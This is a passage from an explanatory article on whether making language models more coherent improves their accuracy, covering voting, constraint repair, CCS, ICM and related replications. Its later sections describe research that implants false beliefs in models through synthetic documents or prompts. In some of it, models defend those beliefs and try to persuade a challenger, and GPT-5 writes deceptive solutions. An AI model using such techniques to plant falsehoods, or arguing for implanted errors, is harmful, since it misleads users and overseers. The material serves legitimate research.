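Mancoridis and Hitzig still found a link between self-consistency and clinical mistakes after controlling for benchmark scores. But they compared different models, so the link doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make its advice worse. Researchers have tested such changes by correcting a model's answers afterwards, training models to give answers that fit together, and training models to believe falsehoods.

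### Taking a vote

The simplest way to make a model more consistent is to ask a question several times and report the most common answer. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to each yes-or-no question 80% of the time. The majority answer from five independent samples then matches the usual answer 94% of the time, so two majority answers agree more often than two single answers. The effect on accuracy depends on how many of the usual answers are right.

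| Questions where the usual answer is right | Accuracy, single answers | Accuracy, votes | Agreement, single answers | Agreement, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 62% | 68% | 68% | 89% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% | 68% | 89% |
| 30 of 100 | 38% | 32% | 68% | 89% |

Agreement rises by the same amount in every row, while accuracy rises, stays the same or falls. Voting replaces occasional answers with the model's usual one. This removes errors when the usual answer is right, but when the usual answer is wrong, voting keeps the error and removes any occasional right answers.

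Voting on each question separately can also introduce contradictions between the answers, as in the voting paradox. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, explain that such contradictions require three or more claims that conflict only when taken together.

### Choosing the cheapest consistent set

Another method revises the whole set of answers at once. BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores a model's answers outside the model and changes those that conflict. ConCoRD, from 2022, uses a second language model to detect which answers conflict. Both systems assign penalties for changing answers and for breaking constraints, and a program searches for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty.

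One natural penalty for changing an answer that the model gives with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is larger for more confident answers. If the answers' errors are independent, the consistent set with the smallest total penalty is also the most probable one. In the two invented examples below, the penalty for breaking a constraint is so large that the best set of answers breaks none.

| Question | Model's answer | Cost of changing it | Answer after repair |
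|---|---|---|---|
| *First sheet* | | | |
| Is Nairobi in Kenya? | Yes (90%) | 2.20 | Yes |
| Is Nairobi in Africa? | Yes (80%) | 1.39 | Yes |
| Is Nairobi in South America? | Yes (60%) | 0.41 | No |
| *Second sheet* | | | |
| Is Nairobi in Peru? | Yes (95%) | 2.94 | Yes |
| Is Nairobi in Africa? | Yes (70%) | 0.85 | No |
| Is Nairobi in South America? | No (55%) | 0.20 | Yes |

Both sheets start with two correct answers out of three. On the first, the repair with the lowest penalty changes the wrong answer, so all three become correct. On the second, the wrong answer is Peru. Changing it has a penalty of 2.94, compared with only 1.05 for changing the two correct answers, so the repair leaves all three wrong.

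This kind of repair relies on the model's most confident answers, so it works well if those tend to be true. If a model is calibrated, only one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence is wrong, so results like the second sheet's will be rare. Such results will be more common on subjects where the model has learned a misconception and states it confidently.

### Training a model on its own conclusions

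Betz and Richardson changed the model itself, drawing on *reflective equilibrium*. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls used this idea to describe how people can justify their principles and their judgments about particular cases by adjusting each to the other until they fit.

As in their 2023 study, the researchers trained small models on texts by simulated authors. They then trained each of the 120 models on its own writing for 600 rounds. In each round, they prompted the model with 200 claims it held strongly, kept its highest-scoring continuations, and trained it on the sentences in them. A model that placed a before b and b before c might write that a comes before c, and the training would strengthen that belief.

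Self-training substantially reduced the contradictions, and each model's beliefs eventually stabilized. Models that were more coherent at the start changed less. Betz and Richardson call the final beliefs "epistemically superior", but they measured consistency and confidence, not accuracy. They had generated the authors' rankings at random, apart from a core that each group shared, so most pairs of items had no true order. The experiment shows that training can make a model more coherent even on questions that have no correct answer.

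On factual questions, making a model more coherent can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on which belief changes. Betz and Richardson found that XLM-RoBERTa, an older language model, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Only the claim about Berlin and Paris is right, since Berlin is slightly north of Warsaw and both are well north of Paris. Reversing any one of the three claims would make the order consistent. Reversing either wrong claim would leave two claims right, but reversing the claim about Berlin and Paris would leave none.

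### Searching for truth without an answer key

Some researchers use coherence to find out what a model knows. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, which trains a probe on the model's internal activity without telling it which statements are true. The probe sees pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If it gives them probabilities p and q, its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

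loss = (1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)².

The first term penalises incoherence, and the second penalises indecision. Without the second term, the probe could reach zero loss by always answering 50%. With both terms, answers of 50% and 50% have a loss of 0.25, 60% and 40% have a loss of 0.16, and 99% and 1% have a loss of 0.0001. The probe therefore learns to give extreme answers even where the model is unsure, so its output is not a credence.

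The loss is also the same if the probe swaps the labels of every statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues therefore reported whichever of the two labelings was more accurate. This requires an answer key, though only to make one choice for a whole dataset, and the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%. In their tests it was often above 80%.

The main objection is that many features besides truth would give an equally low loss. Suppose a prompt mentions that Alice thinks the earth is flat. One sentence in the pair matches Alice's opinion and the other doesn't, so a probe that detects Alice's opinion can have a loss near zero. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can learn a character's opinion instead of the truth.

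The probe can also find something with no obvious meaning. Two philosophers used LLaMA 30b to train CCS probes on simple sentences and their negations. The simplest probes gave almost perfectly coherent answers, with losses of 0.002 to 0.004, but their accuracy was only 53% to 56%, little better than guessing.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem with a stricter test of coherence. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization or ICM, labels a whole set of claims as true or false and scores the labels together:

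score = α × (sum of ln P(each label, given all the other labels)) − number of contradictions.

The first part is *mutual predictability*. To calculate it, the researchers show a pretrained model all the claims and labels except one label and record the probability the model assigns to the missing label. The second part applies simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. α, usually 50 at the start, sets their relative weight.

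ICM might be given four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the same two comparisons between writing correct code and cheating on a programming test. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless breaks no rule, and neither does the reverse. The first labelling scores higher only because ICM's measure of coherence draws on what the model has already learned, including what "harmless" usually means. The coherence graphs described earlier could not separate the two labellings, because reversing every answer left the score unchanged.

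Checking every possible labelling would take too long, so the search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. If this raises the score, the search keeps the change. If the score falls by d, the search keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on. Early on, the search can therefore accept a worse set of labels on the way to a better one.

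The researchers then used the labels to train or prompt Llama models and tested them on new examples. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on the two comparison tasks.

| Task | ICM labels | Answer key or human labels | Majority votes by GPT-4o | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers that reflect common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
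| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

ICM nearly matched training on correct labels, and on the third task it beat training on labels from human annotators. Five people also judged the blog posts, and their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

Wen and colleagues also added random mistakes to a set of correct labels until it was only as accurate as ICM's labels. Models given ICM's labels did better than models given the other set. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels, including the mistakes, fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the coherence of a set of labels can affect what a model learns from them even when their accuracy is held fixed.

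One test showed a clear limit of ICM. The better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than guessing. A preference for poems that mention the sun is coherent, but it doesn't match the model's concept of a good poem.

### How much of the gain comes from coherence?

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same data to find out which parts of ICM matter. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking it directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, so much of the improvement seems to come from showing the model what the task looks like.

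Consistency did help. For each maths problem, the researchers marked the solution the model was most confident in as true, along with any others that gave the same number, and marked the rest as false. Repeatedly training a model on its own answers, marked this way, worked almost as well as training on the answer key. Combining consistency rules with *bootstrapping*, where the model's labels from one round become its examples in the next, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

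The results on common misconceptions are less convincing, because the consistency rule used the answer key. For example, the possible answers to a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The key gives all four the same label, so the rule requires the model to call them all true or all false. If the model correctly labels London false, the rule ensures that it labels the other three correctly too. ICM's 90.9% on this task therefore overstates what coherence can achieve without an answer key.

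Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On one dataset, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples, and someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels gained around 10 percentage points, while most of the simpler unsupervised methods gained nothing or fell to between 50% and 55%. The researchers think small training runs mostly bring out what a model already knows, which coherence can help with, whereas larger ones teach it new facts, which coherence can't supply.

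### When something else fits better than the truth

In these experiments, truth was usually the most obvious pattern in the data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests CCS, bootstrapping and several other methods, but not ICM, on Llama models, using data made so that truth was not the most obvious pattern.

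In one test, each maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and by less than 2 points when one was in a different tense. The researchers suggest that the character's opinion lowered accuracy most because it stood out most to the model.

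Another test used political statements from a fact-checking website. With a prompt about whether the statements were accurate, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Sorting the statements into left and right is a coherent way to label them, and that distinction seems to have been more prominent for the model than the one between true and false.

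Coherence methods can also give confident answers to questions that have no factual answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, the methods labelled the values about as confidently as the maths. Methods trained on easy questions with known answers had similar problems in these tests, so the problem isn't unique to coherence methods. But checking the labels for coherence doesn't reveal it, because they fit together well.

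### A theory of when coherence helps

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why such methods ever work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole set, taking the answers one after another, so the most coherent set is the one with the highest probability.

Choosing the most coherent set of answers can lower the expected number of correct answers, even when the model's probabilities are perfectly accurate. In one example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses. There is a 30% chance that the person puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise, the person puts mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, and each of the four combinations has a 17.5% chance. The most coherent prediction is mayonnaise for both, which gets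 0.6 answers right on average. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries have only a 17.5% chance of both being right, but each has a 35% chance of being right, so predicting them gets 0.7 answers right on average.

The paper's main theorem gives a minimum accuracy for methods that combine some labelled examples with a preference for coherent answers. The guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that generates the true answers. In practice this requires a well-trained model, because the true answers must already be fairly coherent according to its probabilities. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the researchers haven't compared their method with the alternatives.

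In their main experiment, a small Llama model answered 100 school maths problems and then repeatedly revised its answers, using its other answers as examples. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through. Picking the best round afterwards exaggerates that figure, because some rounds do well by luck. However, the researchers also report that too much optimisation can make answers coherent but wrong. To limit this, they generated half of each round's answers using the original examples.

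Qiu and colleagues discuss the objection that their method might settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. They reply that the model has learned from a vast amount of text, so a theory that contradicts most of it will have low coherence. This is a good reply for falsehoods that few sources repeat, but a weaker one for popular misconceptions, to which the model can assign high probability because so much of its training text contains them.

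### Penalising incoherent probabilities

Developers can also train a model to be more coherent by adding a penalty for probabilities that break the laws of probability. For a claim and its negation, with probabilities p and q, the penalty might be (p + q − 1)². On its own, this penalty may improve accuracy only slightly. In the earlier example of 95% for rain and 25% for no rain, removing the incoherence would reduce the squared error only from 1.465 to 1.445 if it stayed dry.

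Such a penalty might help more when it covers many linked questions, since making the answers fit together could expose a mistaken belief behind several of them. But it could also spread that belief to other answers, as on the second Nairobi sheet. Because the same trained numbers produce all of a model's answers, a change that makes one pair coherent can make unrelated answers worse. A model that always answers 50% gets no penalty on claims and their negations, so training also has to reward accurate predictions.

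LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates how probable claims are instead of pursuing goals. In the design that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, one component generates theories to explain data and another uses those theories to answer questions, and both track their uncertainty. The data are meant to keep the probabilities accurate, while reasoning from shared theories should help keep them coherent.

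### Teaching a model something false

The reverse experiment makes a model's answers less accurate and checks whether they still fit together. Some deliberate falsehoods do not fit together well. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and convincing but wrong ones to groups of related maths problems. A very small model assigned the deceptive solutions higher probability than the honest ones when it saw them one at a time, but it was worse at predicting the deceptive solutions from one another. GPT-5 had to make each deceptive solution plausible, but had no common truth to tie them together.

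Researchers can train a model to give false answers that fit together. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted, and researchers train another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Believe It or Not* to teach 24 false claims, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The documents for each claim were based on a detailed description of a world in which it was true, including reasons for it and some of its consequences.

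The researchers then tested whether the claim affected the model's other answers by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. They also challenged the belief in two ways. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense, and they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

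The models used most of the false beliefs in related tasks, kept them when challenged, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model that it was wrong. A judge model decided whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Answers that fitted the false claim showed that the belief was well integrated, but they were also errors, so greater coherence with the implanted belief meant lower accuracy on the subject.

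Two other methods were less successful. Editing the parts of the model associated with a fact often changed the model's answers about one consequence of the fact but not the others. Putting the false claim in the prompt made the model use it in related tasks, but the model often stopped asserting it when challenged, which tests of the related tasks alone would not have shown.

The plausibility of a claim also affected how well models learned it. They readily learned the claims that a golfer had turned down a contract and that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. They had more trouble with claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. A model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems, and the claim affected the model's estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But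 when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to find the errors in a text that made the same claim, it correctly identified the claim as false. The other physics it had learned seems to have limited how far the new belief could spread.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to act on false facts placed between special markers in its prompt. The training documents covered thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it was about. On simple questions about facts outside its training, the share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%, while its scores on three general tests of ability hardly changed. The model's internal activity showed little sign of words such as "false" or "wrong" while it answered. Its beliefs were still weaker under challenge than those produced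 by separate training on a single fact.

### Damage to unrelated beliefs

Implanting a false belief is a clean test only if the rest of the model stays the same. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that the rest often changes too. They trained models on documents that described a fictional habit, such as self-promotion, and mentioned invented companies and people. Afterwards, the models also tended to believe in invented things that the documents had never mentioned. On average, Qwen3-14B's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, was real rose from 3% to 53%.

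The training also weakened the models' preferences. The researchers had each model choose between pairs of items from a list of 500 and estimated P, the probability that it prefers one item to the other. They averaged |2P − 1|, which is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 1 if every choice is certain. For Qwen3-14B, this average fell from 0.65 to 0.33. It measures how decisive a model is, which isn't quite the same as coherence, but a model whose preferences are close to chance will often contradict itself when asked the same question again.

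To reduce this damage, Nutter and colleagues developed *grafting*. They trained an earlier version of the model, from before it learned to act as an assistant, and added the resulting changes to the finished version. The model's estimate of the probability that the Tyrell Corporation is real then rose only to 18%, and the preference score fell only to 0.45. In a separate test with five false facts, grafting implanted the beliefs slightly less strongly than ordinary training did, scoring 82 out of 100 compared with 93. But it prevented 73% of the unwanted belief in invented things and 85% of the drop in the preference score.

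Most of the wider damage therefore came from the training method rather than the falsehoods. With a better method, a model can hold a false belief while keeping most of its other beliefs and preferences, which is much closer to a change in accuracy alone.

### What initial reliability explains

Much of the difference between these results depends on how reliable the model was to begin with. Voting raises accuracy when the model's usual answers are mostly right and lowers it when they are mostly wrong. Qiu and colleagues' theorem gives a stronger guarantee when the pretrained model is better. ICM came closest to matching correct labels with the larger Llama model, and with the smaller one it fell moderately short on the test of common misconceptions.

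But average reliability isn't enough to predict how accuracy will change. The two Nairobi sheets started with the same number of correct answers, but after repair one had three and the other had none. The result depended on whether the most confident answer was true, because the others had to adjust to it. In Canavan and colleagues' tests, adding a character's opinion lowered accuracy even though the model and the maths problems stayed the same. The methods could still have found the right answers, but another pattern was more prominent.

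Accuracy also depends on the amount of optimisation. When Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM, the search first made the labels more accurate, but as it continued they became less accurate than guessing. A developer who wants to use coherence to improve accuracy therefore needs some questions with known answers to check that the method has found the truth and to decide when to stop.
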